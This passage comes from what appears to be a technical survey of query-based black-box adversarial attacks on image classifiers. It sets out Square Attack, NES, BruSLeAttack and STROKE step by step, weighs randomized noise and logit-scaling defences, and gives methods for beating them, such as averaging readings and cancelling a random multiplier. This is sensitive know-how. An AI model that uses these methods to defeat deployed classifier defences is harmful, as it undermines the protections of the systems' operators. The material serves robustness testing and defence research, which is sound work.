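SignHunter is a poor choice under an l2 budget because it spreads the budget evenly over all pixels. On a 28 by 28 digit image, an l2 budget of 2.5 allows a change of only 0.09 per pixel, whereas a few large changes might work far better. Andriushchenko and colleagues report an extreme case in which a digit classifier trained to resist attacks kept 94.9% accuracy against SignHunter and 2.4% against Square Attack.

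### Square Attack: repainting patches

Square Attack also moves pixel values to the edge of the l-infinity budget, but it chooses the position of each patch freely instead of following a grid:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Look up the current side length of the square in a fixed schedule.
3. Place the square at random. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
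4. Clip every value to within ε of its original and to the permitted pixel range.
5. Query the result, and keep it if the margin loss falls.
6. Go back to line 2, unless the loss is below zero or the query budget has run out.

The change is 2ε so that, with clipping, the new value doesn't depend on the old one. Adding 2ε moves a value from −ε to +ε, and clipping keeps a value already at +ε where it is. Each proposal therefore sets the whole square to one of eight colour shifts, regardless of its previous values. The attack uses nearly the full perturbation budget from its first query, and unlike SimBA it can overwrite its mistakes.

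The first square covers 5% of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Later squares are smaller, so they refine the large changes made by the early ones. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the square's area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. Its side is 25 pixels after 50 steps, 13 after 1,000 and 3 at the end.

The schedule scales in proportion to the query limit, so the squares shrink four times as fast in a run limited to 2,500 queries as in one limited to 10,000. The first 2,500 queries of the longer run are therefore a different attack from the shorter run, so a tester has to choose the limit before starting.

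An l2 limit needs a different proposal, because a larger change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest. The attacker picks two windows at random, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed amount to add a pattern in the other. The pattern has two centres of opposite sign and fades away from them. The perturbation's l2 norm stays at the limit throughout, except for what clipping to the pixel range removes.

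Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each part of the l-infinity design on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05. Every version eventually fooled the classifier on every image, so the query counts are directly comparable:

| Changed region | Signs | Starting image | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
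| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square makes the biggest difference, cutting the mean number of queries from 339 to 73 when each channel has a single sign. The stripes have less effect on the mean but more than halve the median. On VGG-16, the full attack had a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images.

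### Why large patches suit convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every pixel value under the filter by the matching weight and adds the results. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, each output can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it can reach that maximum only if every pixel under the filter changes.

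Scattered changes almost never achieve this. If 5% of the pixels change at random, the chance that all nine pixels under a 3 by 3 filter are among them is 0.05 to the ninth power, or about two in a trillion. A solid patch does much better. In a rectangle of a by b pixels, a filter of s by s fits completely in

(a − s + 1) × (b − s + 1)

positions. For a 3 by 3 filter and 36 changed pixels, that makes 16 positions in a 6 by 6 square, 14 in a 4 by 9 rectangle and none in a 2 by 18 strip. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square gives the most positions. A 50 by 50 square gives 2,304.

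A similar calculation suggests why one sign per channel helps. If all nine weights of a filter equal w, changing every pixel by +ε shifts the output by 9wε. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 3wε. Filters that detect edges have weights that sum to about zero, so they respond to the border of the square rather than its interior. They also respond to stripes.

This reasoning covers only the largest possible effect on the first layer, so the measured query counts are better evidence than the theory. It also doesn't explain why some networks are harder to attack than others. Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother boundaries between classes. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, but ConvNeXt-T is convolutional.

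### BruSLeAttack: a few pixels, chosen from experience

Under an l0 budget, the attacker may change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. *Back in Black* (2021) describes an older way to choose the pixels, which ranks single-pixel changes by their effect on the scores. Trying even one colour per pixel on a 32 by 32 image takes 1,024 queries before the attack can combine any changes. *Sparse-RS* (2020) instead used random search to choose pixels, patches or frames around the image, and reported that its few-pixel version had a higher success rate than the best attacks with full access to the model.

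BruSLeAttack goes further by learning from its earlier queries. Javeri and colleagues describe the main idea, which amounts to this loop:

1. Create one synthetic image and keep it fixed for the whole attack.
2. Choose as many pixel positions as the budget allows, and copy the synthetic image's pixels into the original at those positions.
3. Query the result and compare its loss with the best so far.
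4. Use the record of which replacements helped to choose the next set of positions.

Because the synthetic image is fixed, the attacker has to search only for positions, not colours. There are still about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 1,024, so blind guessing would be hopeless. The attacker instead uses a Bayesian search, which starts with an expectation of which positions are useful and uses the record of earlier results to revise it after each query.

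Dashtbani and colleagues ran BruSLeAttack on undefended classifiers. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it succeeded on 99.1% of images by changing 10 pixels, with an average of 98 queries, and on all of them by changing 30 pixels, with an average of 22 queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it succeeded on all 200 test images, with an average of 425 queries when changing 100 pixels and 160 when changing 300. These figures don't show whether BruSLeAttack is better than Square Attack, because the two attacks work under different norms.

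### STROKE: drawing lines on the image

Some recent attacks use visible marks. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, cover parts of the image with thin, solid rectangles at any angle, which look like scratches. The attack lowers the probability of the original class, or raises that of the target, in two phases:

1. Add: draw 25 random rectangles one at a time on the current image, query each version and keep the best. Repeat until the rectangles cover the intended area.
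2. Refine: remove one rectangle and try 25 replacements for it, keeping any that improve on the current result. Then move on to the next rectangle.

For untargeted attacks, the rectangles are 24 pixels long and either 1 pixel wide (at the 1% area setting) or 2 pixels wide (at 2%). Either way, about 21 of them cover the allowed area on a 224 by 224 image, and placing them takes about 525 queries. Ellipses and circles also worked well, so the exact shape doesn't seem to matter much.

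Gupta and colleagues ran their attack against two others on the same 500 ImageNet images and hardware. The target was a ResNet-50, with a 2% area setting and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT, irregular patches (2025) | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS, one patch, from Sparse-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

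STROKE is about a hundred times faster than IMPACT, but it's not clear that it needs fewer queries. In successful attacks, STROKE uses a mean of about 650 queries and IMPACT about 440, so STROKE's overall mean is lower because it fails less often. However, some of its extra successes may have been on harder images, which would raise its mean for successful attacks.

The 2% threshold also applies to the average coverage of the whole batch, not to each image. STROKE switches from adding rectangles to refining when that average reaches 2%. Images on which the attack has already succeeded get no more rectangles but still count towards the average, so the others can go above 2%. That may account for part of STROKE's higher success rate.

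Results on other networks vary. At the 2% setting, untargeted attacks succeeded on all images against VGG-16, with a mean of 176 queries, and on 95.2% against ViT-B/16, with a mean of 1,131. Targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded only 43.0% of the time, compared with the 57.8% that IMPACT's developers reported for their attack.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) also searches pixel by pixel, but its tests allowed up to 20,000 queries, twice the usual limit. Neither GreedyPixel nor STROKE gives a tester a reason to replace Square Attack under an ordinary l-infinity budget.

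### Comparing the attacks on undefended classifiers

Dashtbani and colleagues provide the most recent side-by-side figures. They used an l-infinity budget of 0.05, a limit of 10,000 queries and, for these five attacks, the code from BlackboxBench. Each entry gives the mean number of queries on successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets:

| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 |
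|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 74 (100%) | 115 (100%) | 261 (100%) |
| SignHunter | 314 (100%) | 213 (100%) | 274 (100%) |
| Bandits | 428 (99.6%) | 213 (100%) | 338 (100%) |
| NES | 1,406 (99.3%) | 347 (99.5%) | 548 (99.0%) |
| ZO-signSGD | 1,615 (79.2%) | 371 (94.6%) | 497 (85.3%) |

Every attack except ZO-signSGD succeeds on at least 99% of the images, so failures barely distort their mean query counts. Square Attack needs the fewest queries on all three classifiers, but its lead varies widely. NES needs 19 times as many queries as Square Attack on the ImageNet classifier but only about twice as many on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, where SignHunter needs almost as few as Square Attack.

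The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the gaps between their query counts. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested them on a ResNet-50 with the same two budgets and reported 73 queries for Square Attack, close to the 74 above. However, they reported 129 for SignHunter instead of 314, and 727 for Bandits instead of 428. Settings and code can evidently change an attack's query count by a factor of two or more.

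The 2022 comparison by Chen and colleagues used smaller perturbation budgets and stopped at 2,500 queries. It reports accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, after 100 queries | CIFAR-10, after 2,500 | ImageNet, after 100 queries | ImageNet, after 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Square Attack | 39.4% | 0.09% | 52.3% | 9.3% |
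| SignHunter | 41.1% | 0.04% | 53.1% | 13.9% |
| SimBA | 53.0% | 4.0% | 71.8% | 20.9% |
| NES | 83.4% | 12.2% | 77.1% | 64.9% |
| Bandits | 69.9% | 41.0% | 71.3% | 65.8% |

Both classifiers are WideResNets, with l-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Square Attack and SignHunter are nearly tied here. The two gradient-estimation attacks do far worse than in the 2026 figures, and NES fooled the ImageNet classifier on no additional images within its first 100 queries.

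The smaller budgets explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues also rounded every query to whole colour levels, which can erase the tiny changes a gradient-estimation attack uses to probe the classifier. Square Attack changes values by up to 2ε, or 16 levels on CIFAR-10, so rounding has almost no effect on it. Chen and colleagues did not measure the effect of rounding separately, so its share of the difference is unknown.

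Square Attack's lead is much less certain under an l2 budget. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with a budget of 5, Dashtbani and colleagues measured 98.5% success and 1,264 queries for Square Attack, and 99.5% success and 2,308 queries for Bandits. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, with a budget of 1, Bandits succeeded more often (98.1% against 96.2%) and used fewer queries (1,464 against 2,054). Tuning may be part of the reason, because Dashtbani and colleagues started Square Attack with squares covering 5% of the image for both norms, whereas its designers use 10% for l2.

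Chen and colleagues call Square Attack the most effective score-based attack in their tests, and their figures broadly support that. In BlackboxBench, however, Zheng and colleagues rank it best only among random-search methods. They name SignHunter the best at gradient estimation and MCG, which uses a second model, the best score-based attack overall. Square Attack is therefore not the strongest choice for an attacker who has a suitable second model.

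### Which attack to run first

A tester who can see only the classifier's scores should start with Square Attack. Under an l-infinity budget, it has needed the fewest queries in nearly every comparison, and its main setting needs little adjustment. SignHunter is a good second choice for that budget. Under an l2 budget, the tester should run both Square Attack and Bandits, with settings chosen for that norm. If the attacker can change only a few pixels, BruSLeAttack is a better starting point.

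NES adds little on an undefended classifier once Square Attack has succeeded. It is worth running when Square Attack fails on many images, especially if the classifier adds randomness to its scores. In most of Dashtbani and colleagues' tests of randomized defences, NES succeeded more often than Square Attack. With the widest range of random scaling on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, NES succeeded on 73% of images, compared with 43% for Square Attack. The NES variant for services that return only the top few scores is also useful for targeted attacks.

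## Why both kinds of attack need a consistent loss trend

A score-based attack needs scores that rank images in the right order, even if they are inaccurate, so that an image closer to misclassification shows a lower loss. A defender can distort the scores heavily without hindering the attack while preserving their order, but small changes that differ on every query can stop most of the attacker's progress.

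Fu and colleagues distinguish the true loss, computed from the classifier's real scores, from the observed loss, which the attacker computes from the scores it receives. Below, a "reading" means the observed loss from one query.

Doubling every logit, or dividing them all by a temperature, does not change which of two images has the lower loss. The same is true of any fixed rule under which the observed loss rises whenever the true loss rises. Gradient estimation also still works after doubling, because every estimated slope doubles and keeps its sign. If the attacker uses probability margins, a few close comparisons may change because those margins also depend on the other classes, but taking logarithms of the probabilities restores the order.

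Now suppose the multiplier changes with every query. The cat photograph has a true loss of 1.5, and its slightly altered version has a true loss of 0.5. If the multiplier is 0.6 for the original and 4 for the altered version, the readings are 0.9 and 2.0. The altered version wrongly appears to have the higher loss, so the attacker discards it, even though it was two thirds of the way to success. This happens even though the label and the ranking of the classes were correct for both images.

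### Wrong decisions in random search

Suppose that each reading is the true loss plus independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that a candidate image lowers the true loss by D. The attacker compares two readings. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of s√2, so the chance of rejecting the better image is

P(wrong) = Φ(−D / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The chance of accepting a change that raises the loss by D is the same.

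With s = 1 and D = 0.05, the attacker decides wrongly 49% of the time, which is close to chance. Averaging k readings of each image divides s by √k. Reducing the error rate to 10% takes about 1,300 readings per image, so a budget of 10,000 queries covers only seven images. With D = 1, the error rate starts at 24%, and averaging four readings per image reduces it to about 8%. An attack that makes large changes to the loss therefore tolerates noise much better than one that makes small changes.

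How many wrong decisions an attacker can afford depends on how often the proposals are good. Let q be the share of proposals that lower the loss by D, let the rest raise it by D, and let p be the error rate. The attacker accepts a good proposal with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so the average fall in the loss per proposal is

D × [q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = D × (q − p)

If half the proposals are good, an error rate of 49% leaves about 3% of the normal progress. If only one in ten is good, the same error rate moves the image away from misclassification, and the attacker makes progress only if the error rate is below 10%.

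### One falsely low reading can block the search

The formula assumes that the attacker queries both images again for each comparison. Random-search attacks normally save a query by storing the loss of the best image so far. When the loss is noisy, this hurts the attack, because the attacker stores a reading only when it is low, and some readings are low only by chance.

Suppose the current image has a true loss of 5, s is 1, and the stored reading is 2.5. A new candidate with a true loss of 4 is a large improvement, but it can replace the current image only if its own reading is below 2.5, which happens 6.7% of the time. A candidate with a true loss of 4.95 succeeds only 0.7% of the time. A stored reading this low is not unusual, because the lowest of 100 readings of images with the same true loss is on average 2.5 standard deviations below that loss.

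Each time a candidate is accepted because its loss reading happened to be low, the next candidate has to beat an even lower reading. The attacker can avoid this by querying the current image again for every comparison, which doubles the number of queries per proposal but returns the error rate to the value the formula gives.

### Noise in gradient estimates

In the earlier two-pixel example, exact scores gave an estimate of (1.25, −0.625), in the same direction as the true gradient of (2, −1). Now add 0.06 to one reading, the positive probe along the second direction, so that it is 1.540 instead of 1.480. The slope along that direction changes from −2 to

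(1.540 − 1.520) / 0.02 = 1

and its contribution changes from (1, −2) to (−0.5, 1). The average with the first direction's (1.5, 0.75) is now (0.5, 0.875), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The error was only 4% of the loss, but dividing it by 0.02, the distance between the two probes, made it fifty times larger. With the probe size of 0.001 that NES used on ImageNet, the factor would be 500.

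A gradient estimate also has an error when the scores are exact, because the attacker tries so few directions. To compare the two errors, write out what one pair of probes contributes when the loss is linear:

(g·u)·u + [(e₁ − e₂) / (2σ)]·u

Here g is the true gradient, u the random direction, σ the probe size, and e₁ and e₂ the errors in the two readings. In d dimensions u has a length of about √d. The first term's typical error at right angles to the gradient is therefore |g|√d. In the second term, the fraction has a standard deviation of s√2 / (2σ), or s / (σ√2), which gives a typical length of s√d / (σ√2). The noise is the larger of the two when

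s > √2 · σ · |g|

Both errors shrink at the same rate as the attacker adds pairs, so more pairs do not change which is larger. Let r be the squared ratio of the noise error to the sampling error, r = s² / (2σ²|g|²). The cosine similarity between the estimate from n pairs and the true gradient becomes

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d/n)(1 + r))

Noise thus multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy by 1 + r. In the earlier example, each of 150,528 values has a slope of 0.001 or −0.001, so |g| is about 0.39. With a probe size of 0.001, noise of 0.00055 on each reading adds as much error as the sampling does, and noise of 0.01 raises the number of pairs about 330-fold. With a probe ten times as large, noise of 0.01 raises it about fourfold. An attacker can therefore counter noise by enlarging the probe, up to the point where the loss is no longer close to linear between the probes.

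The formula also implies that an attacker with a fixed total number of queries does better to try new directions than to repeat the same probes. If the attacker queries each pair M times, the factor 1 + r becomes M + r, which is smallest when M is 1. This is because a new direction averages out both kinds of error, while a repeated one averages out only the noise.

### Rounding and saturation

Scores can also lose their order without any randomness. Suppose a classifier with two classes returns probabilities to two decimals. The top probability shows as 1.00 once it reaches 0.995, and this happens at a logit margin of

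ln(0.995 / 0.005) ≈ 5.3

Above that margin, the classifier returns 1.00 and 0.00 for every image. A random-search attacker sees no candidate with a lower loss and rejects them all, while a gradient-estimation attacker finds a slope of zero in every direction. Rounding to four decimals raises the limit to about 9.9. Neural networks are often overconfident, so many unaltered photographs may start above such a limit.

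Below the limit, the attacker sees the loss change only in steps. At a logit margin of 3, a step of 0.01 in the top probability corresponds to a change of about 0.22 in the margin, compared with 0.04 at a margin of zero. A large patch can move the loss by several steps, but a tiny probe usually leaves the reported value unchanged. Repeating the query doesn't help because the same image always gives the same rounded number, so the attacker has to make larger changes.

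ZOO uses logarithms to work around saturation, where the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that they hardly change. This works only if the classifier returns the probabilities with enough decimal places.

### Noise on the input

The simplest randomized defence adds a little noise to each image before classifying it. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) point out that query attacks rely on the output belonging to the exact image submitted. They found that the noise neutralized most of the eight attacks they tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy.

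Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such results overestimate the protection small noise gives, because the attacker can respond with larger probes. Their defence answers a query for x with the classifier's scores for x + νv, where v is standard normal noise drawn anew for each query and ν sets its size. Their main theoretical claim is that protection depends on the ratio of ν to the attacker's probe size.

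The noise formula above leads to the same conclusion. If the loss is close to linear, noise of size ν on the pixels produces noise of about s = ν|g| in the reading. The gradient's length cancels out of r, which becomes ν² / (2σ²). With ν = 0.02 and a probe size of σ = 0.001, r is 200. If the attacker's probe is as large as the defender's noise, r is 0.5. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on a CIFAR-10 classifier when the noise and probe were both 0.01.

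Their theorems are weaker evidence than they look. The first gives an upper bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimation attack needs, and this bound grows with the square of ν/σ + 0.71. For ν = 0.02 and σ = 0.001, the bound is about 860 times what it would be without noise. However, an upper bound doesn't prove that an attacker needs that many queries.

A theorem on random search has a similar weakness. It states that noise flips the sign of a comparison with a probability of at most

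2 · L₀ · ν · √d / |h|

where L₀ is the steepest slope of the loss and h is the true change in loss. A normal random direction times μ, the attacker's step size, can change the loss by at most about L₀μ√d. The bound is therefore at least 2ν/μ, which exceeds 1 as soon as the noise is more than half the step size. A probability can never exceed 1, so the theorem says nothing about exactly the cases in which the defence is meant to work.

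Qin and colleagues attacked classifiers defended with ν = 0.02, using the probe size and number of repeated readings that worked best for each attack. Square Attack failed on 11.6% of images on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet and 10.1% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues tested the same defence on the same types of classifier with Square Attack at its usual settings, and it failed on about 24% and 25% of images, respectively. Much of the protection in the later test may therefore come from not adapting the attack to the defence.

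Enlarging the probes too far weakens the attack. When Qin and colleagues raised the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can't add unlimited noise either, because noise lowers the classifier's accuracy. With ν = 0.02, the WideResNet's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6%. Briefly retraining it on noisy images let the defender raise ν to 0.05 with an accuracy of 92.4%, and Square Attack then failed on 37.8% of images. Adding noise to adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images, raised Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 49.9% to 73.0%.

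### Noise on the scores and inside the network

A defender can instead leave the image unchanged and perturb the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analyses the simplest version, in which the classifier adds small random noise to every output.

In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) add noise only when the classifier is unsure. If the top probability is below a threshold θ, their defence adds Gaussian noise to every class's probability (which they call "softmax logits") and clips the results to between 0 and 1. The idea is that few ordinary images have such low confidence, but an attack has to pass through that region to get from one class to another. With θ = 0.3 and noise of 0.1, ImageNet classifiers lost between 0.5% and 1.5% accuracy, and the success rate of targeted NES fell from 100% to 8%.

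That reasoning works better for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. An untargeted attacker can move an image directly from one class to the closest other class. If those two classes share nearly all the probability, the top probability at the crossing is close to 0.5 and never falls below a threshold of 0.3. Aithal and Li's untargeted results fit this explanation. On ImageNet with θ = 0.3, SimBA still succeeded on 96% of images and Square Attack on 38%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Square Attack succeeded on 89% with θ = 0.5 but only 10% with θ = 0.7, where the noise is present on both sides of the crossing.

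Aithal and Li tested attackers with different step sizes and with query budgets of up to ten billion per image, and found that neither made much difference. The large budgets are weaker evidence than they appear, because the attacks must have stopped or stalled long before using them up. At 1,000 queries a second, ten billion queries would take almost four months for a single image. A larger budget doesn't help a stalled search unless the attacker uses the extra queries to measure the loss more accurately, for example by averaging several readings.

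Noise can also be added in a third place, inside the network. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds it to hidden features, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the pixels and the logits. The method needs no retraining, but the noise level depends heavily on the network. Dashtbani and colleagues searched for the best level and arrived at 0.35 for one CIFAR-10 classifier and 2.5 for another.

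Noise in any of these three places can change the predicted label, which lowers accuracy and makes an attack's success harder to measure. An attacker can move an image close to the decision boundary and wait for the noise to push it across. If the tester counts the first wrong label as a success, the classifier will label some of those images correctly when it sees them again.

### Random Logit Scaling

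Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, avoids changing labels. For each query, it draws a multiplier m uniformly between two positive limits a and b and multiplies all the logits by it. The largest logit stays the largest. If two classes had probabilities p_i and p_j, the ratio of the new ones is

p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m

A multiplier m above 1 raises the classifier's apparent confidence, and one below 1 lowers it. The margin loss in logits becomes m times the true loss.

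When the multipliers range from 0.5 to 10, an attacker who compares two fresh readings ranks the images in the wrong order 44% of the time if the candidate's true loss is 10% lower than the current image's. Even if the candidate's true loss is half the current image's, the attacker rejects it 22% of the time. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 changes these figures only slightly, to 45% and 25%, because they depend on the ratio of the two multipliers, not their size.

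The wider range makes a stored reading much more harmful. Multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 average about 500, but the lowest of 100 draws is typically about 10. Once the attacker has stored a reading with a multiplier of 10, a candidate whose true loss is half as large has only a 2% chance of producing a lower reading.

Measurements of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fit this explanation. With the wider range, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of images within 1,000 queries and on only 46.2% within 10,000. Against input noise of 0.01, the extra queries raised its success rate from 76% to 86%. Dashtbani and colleagues take the small gain with the wider range as a sign of genuine robustness, but the attack could equally have got stuck on a falsely low reading. Re-querying the current image for every comparison would show which explanation is right.

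Javeri and colleagues suspect that saturation also contributes, because large multipliers can push the returned probabilities to 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. For a two-class image with a true logit margin of 1.5, the top probability rounds to 1.00 at any multiplier above about 3.5. With multiplier limits of 0.5 and 10, this happens in 68% of queries.

This defence makes confidence scores less reliable. The ResNet-18's average calibration error rose from 0.027 undefended to 0.040 with the narrower range and 0.045 with the wider one. Dashtbani and colleagues report that the narrower range distorts the probabilities less than the noise defences do on CIFAR-10. Javeri and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet, where the summed absolute change in the probabilities averaged 0.33 for random scaling, 0.26 for logit noise and 0.11 for input noise.

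### Which attacks withstand the noise

Dashtbani and colleagues compared all four types of randomization under an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. These are the success rates of NES and Square Attack:

| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: NES | Square | VGG-16, CIFAR-10: NES | Square | ResNet-50, ImageNet: NES | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
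| Input noise, 0.01 | 96% | 90% | 98% | 69% | 97% | 86% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 88% | 79% | 89% | 55% | 84% | 75% |
| Logit noise | 87% | 66% | 80% | 95% | 78% | 88% |
| Feature noise | 85% | 71% | 75% | 54% | 80% | 78% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 79% | 60% | 55% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73% | 43% | 47% | 22% | 57% | 49% |

With a CIFAR-10 WideResNet added as a fourth classifier, NES beats Square Attack in 21 of 24 combinations of defence and classifier. The three exceptions are logit noise on VGG-16, logit noise on ImageNet, and the narrower random scaling on ImageNet, where the two attacks are nearly level.

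Much of NES's advantage probably comes from not relying on a stored reading. It takes new readings at every step and discards the old ones, so its errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps. Square Attack keeps one reading until a better one replaces it. SignHunter, which uses the same accept-or-reject rule, does even worse, with 19% success against the narrower scaling on the ResNet-18. Bandits estimates gradients, as NES does, but its success rate is only 26% in that setting and 2% with the wider range. It shifts its guess in proportion to the difference between two readings, so one very inaccurate difference may distort the guess for many rounds.

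Square Attack's success against logit noise is harder to explain, because the same noise hurt the attack badly on the ResNet-18. Logit noise has a fixed size, so it matters less on a classifier whose logits are further apart. On such a classifier, Square Attack's large patches may change the loss by more than the noise does.

The logit noise row is probably not a fair test of Aithal and Li's defence. Dashtbani and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues both cite that defence as the source of the method, but they describe it as noise on logits and mention no confidence threshold.

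The figures for random scaling are also somewhat uncertain. In a separate test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Dashtbani and colleagues report 69% success for Square Attack against the narrower range on the ResNet-18, nine percentage points more than in the table. Javeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries and found 47% success on that type of classifier. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 they found 60%, the same as the table reports for ten times as many queries. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

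No defence of this kind can protect an image if a large change to it fools the classifier outright. When Square Attack succeeded against the wider scaling on ImageNet, it needed only 14 queries on average, too few for the attacker to have learned much from the scores. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 0.1, Square Attack beat the wider scaling for 85% of images with the ResNet-18 and 87% on ImageNet.

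### What averaging recovers

The standard adaptive attack on a randomized defence is to query the same image several times and average the results. The literature calls this expectation over transformation, or EOT. Qin and colleagues tested it against input noise of 0.02 with the total fixed at 10,000 queries, so an attacker who took ten readings per image could try only a tenth as many images. These are the success rates:

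| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 reading | CIFAR-10, 10 readings | ImageNet, 1 reading | ImageNet, 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.9% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 82.9% |
| SignHunter | 63.3% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 30.4% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 51.0% |
| NES | 51.6% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Taking ten readings recovered more than half of the performance that Square Attack had lost to noise on CIFAR-10, without increasing the total budget. NES gained little on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse on ImageNet, much as the M + r formula suggests. It did better with ten times the total budget, but its ImageNet success rate rose only to 30.9%. NES used a probe size of 0.001 in this test against noise of 0.02, so a larger probe would have helped more than repeating the readings.

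Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error of an attack that averages its readings. Part of that bound remains however many readings the attacker takes, so they conclude that averaging can help only so much. However, an upper bound doesn't prove that any error remains. Averaging recovers the mean loss over noisy versions of the submitted image, not the loss of the image itself. But the defended classifier always answers for a noisy image, so the mean loss is close to what the attacker wants to lower.

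Dashtbani and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a ResNet-18, using Square Attack against each defence:

| Defence | 1 reading | 10 readings | 25 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 57% | 83% | 97% | 84% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57% | 74% | 95% | 85% |
| Logit noise | 57% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Feature noise | 59% | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 55% | 62% | 74% |
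| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 43% | 76% | 73% |

The first two columns both allow 1,000 rounds of the attack, so an attacker who takes ten readings per round can make up to 10,000 queries, while one who takes a single reading can make only 1,000. The gain from taking ten readings, 15 percentage points for the narrower scaling and 6 for the wider one, therefore reflects both better readings and more queries.

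With 25 readings or more, random scaling gives much less protection. Dashtbani and colleagues call 100 readings per image extreme and resource-intensive, but successful attacks against either range averaged fewer than 1,000 queries with 25 readings and about 2,000 with 100, well within the usual limit of 10,000. The jump from 43% to 76% for the wider range is oddly large. The tests with 25 and 100 readings also used a different number of images, so the two halves of the table may not be strictly comparable.

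If the attacker averages logits, the wider range of multipliers should be hardly any safer. A single reading's standard deviation is 52% of its mean for multipliers between 0.5 and 10, and 58% for those between 0.5 and 1,000. Averaging ten readings reduces these to about 17% and 18%. The table's larger gap at ten readings could come from stored low readings with extreme multipliers, or from saturated probabilities, which contain almost no information to average.

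Javeri and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ViT-B/16 defended by the narrower scaling, averaging ten readings, and succeeded on 36% of images. They add that averaging removes random variation but not a fixed bias, so it cannot undo a defence that reverses the loss trend the same way every time.

### Cancelling the random multiplier

Averaging is a wasteful way to attack random scaling, because one query already contains several numbers with the same multiplier. If the defence multiplies every logit by m, it also multiplies every difference between logits by m. Dividing one difference by another removes m completely:

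R = (z_y − z_a) / (z_y − z_b)

Here y is the correct class, a is its strongest rival, and b is some other class. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, R is 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5 whatever the multiplier. For the altered version, with logits of 3.4, 2.9 and 1.0, R is 0.5 / 2.4, or about 0.21. Like the margin loss, R reaches zero exactly when the rival's logit equals the correct class's. An attacker who receives probabilities can subtract their logarithms to get the same logit differences.

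R is not a perfect substitute for the margin loss. If the fox logit falls from 1.0 to 0 and the others stay the same, R falls from 0.5 to 0.375 even though the attack has made no progress. Dividing by the spread of all the logits instead would reduce this problem, particularly with 1,000 classes, because no single class would affect the result much. Both versions give the same image the same value on every query, so the attacker can use an ordinary search without repeated readings.

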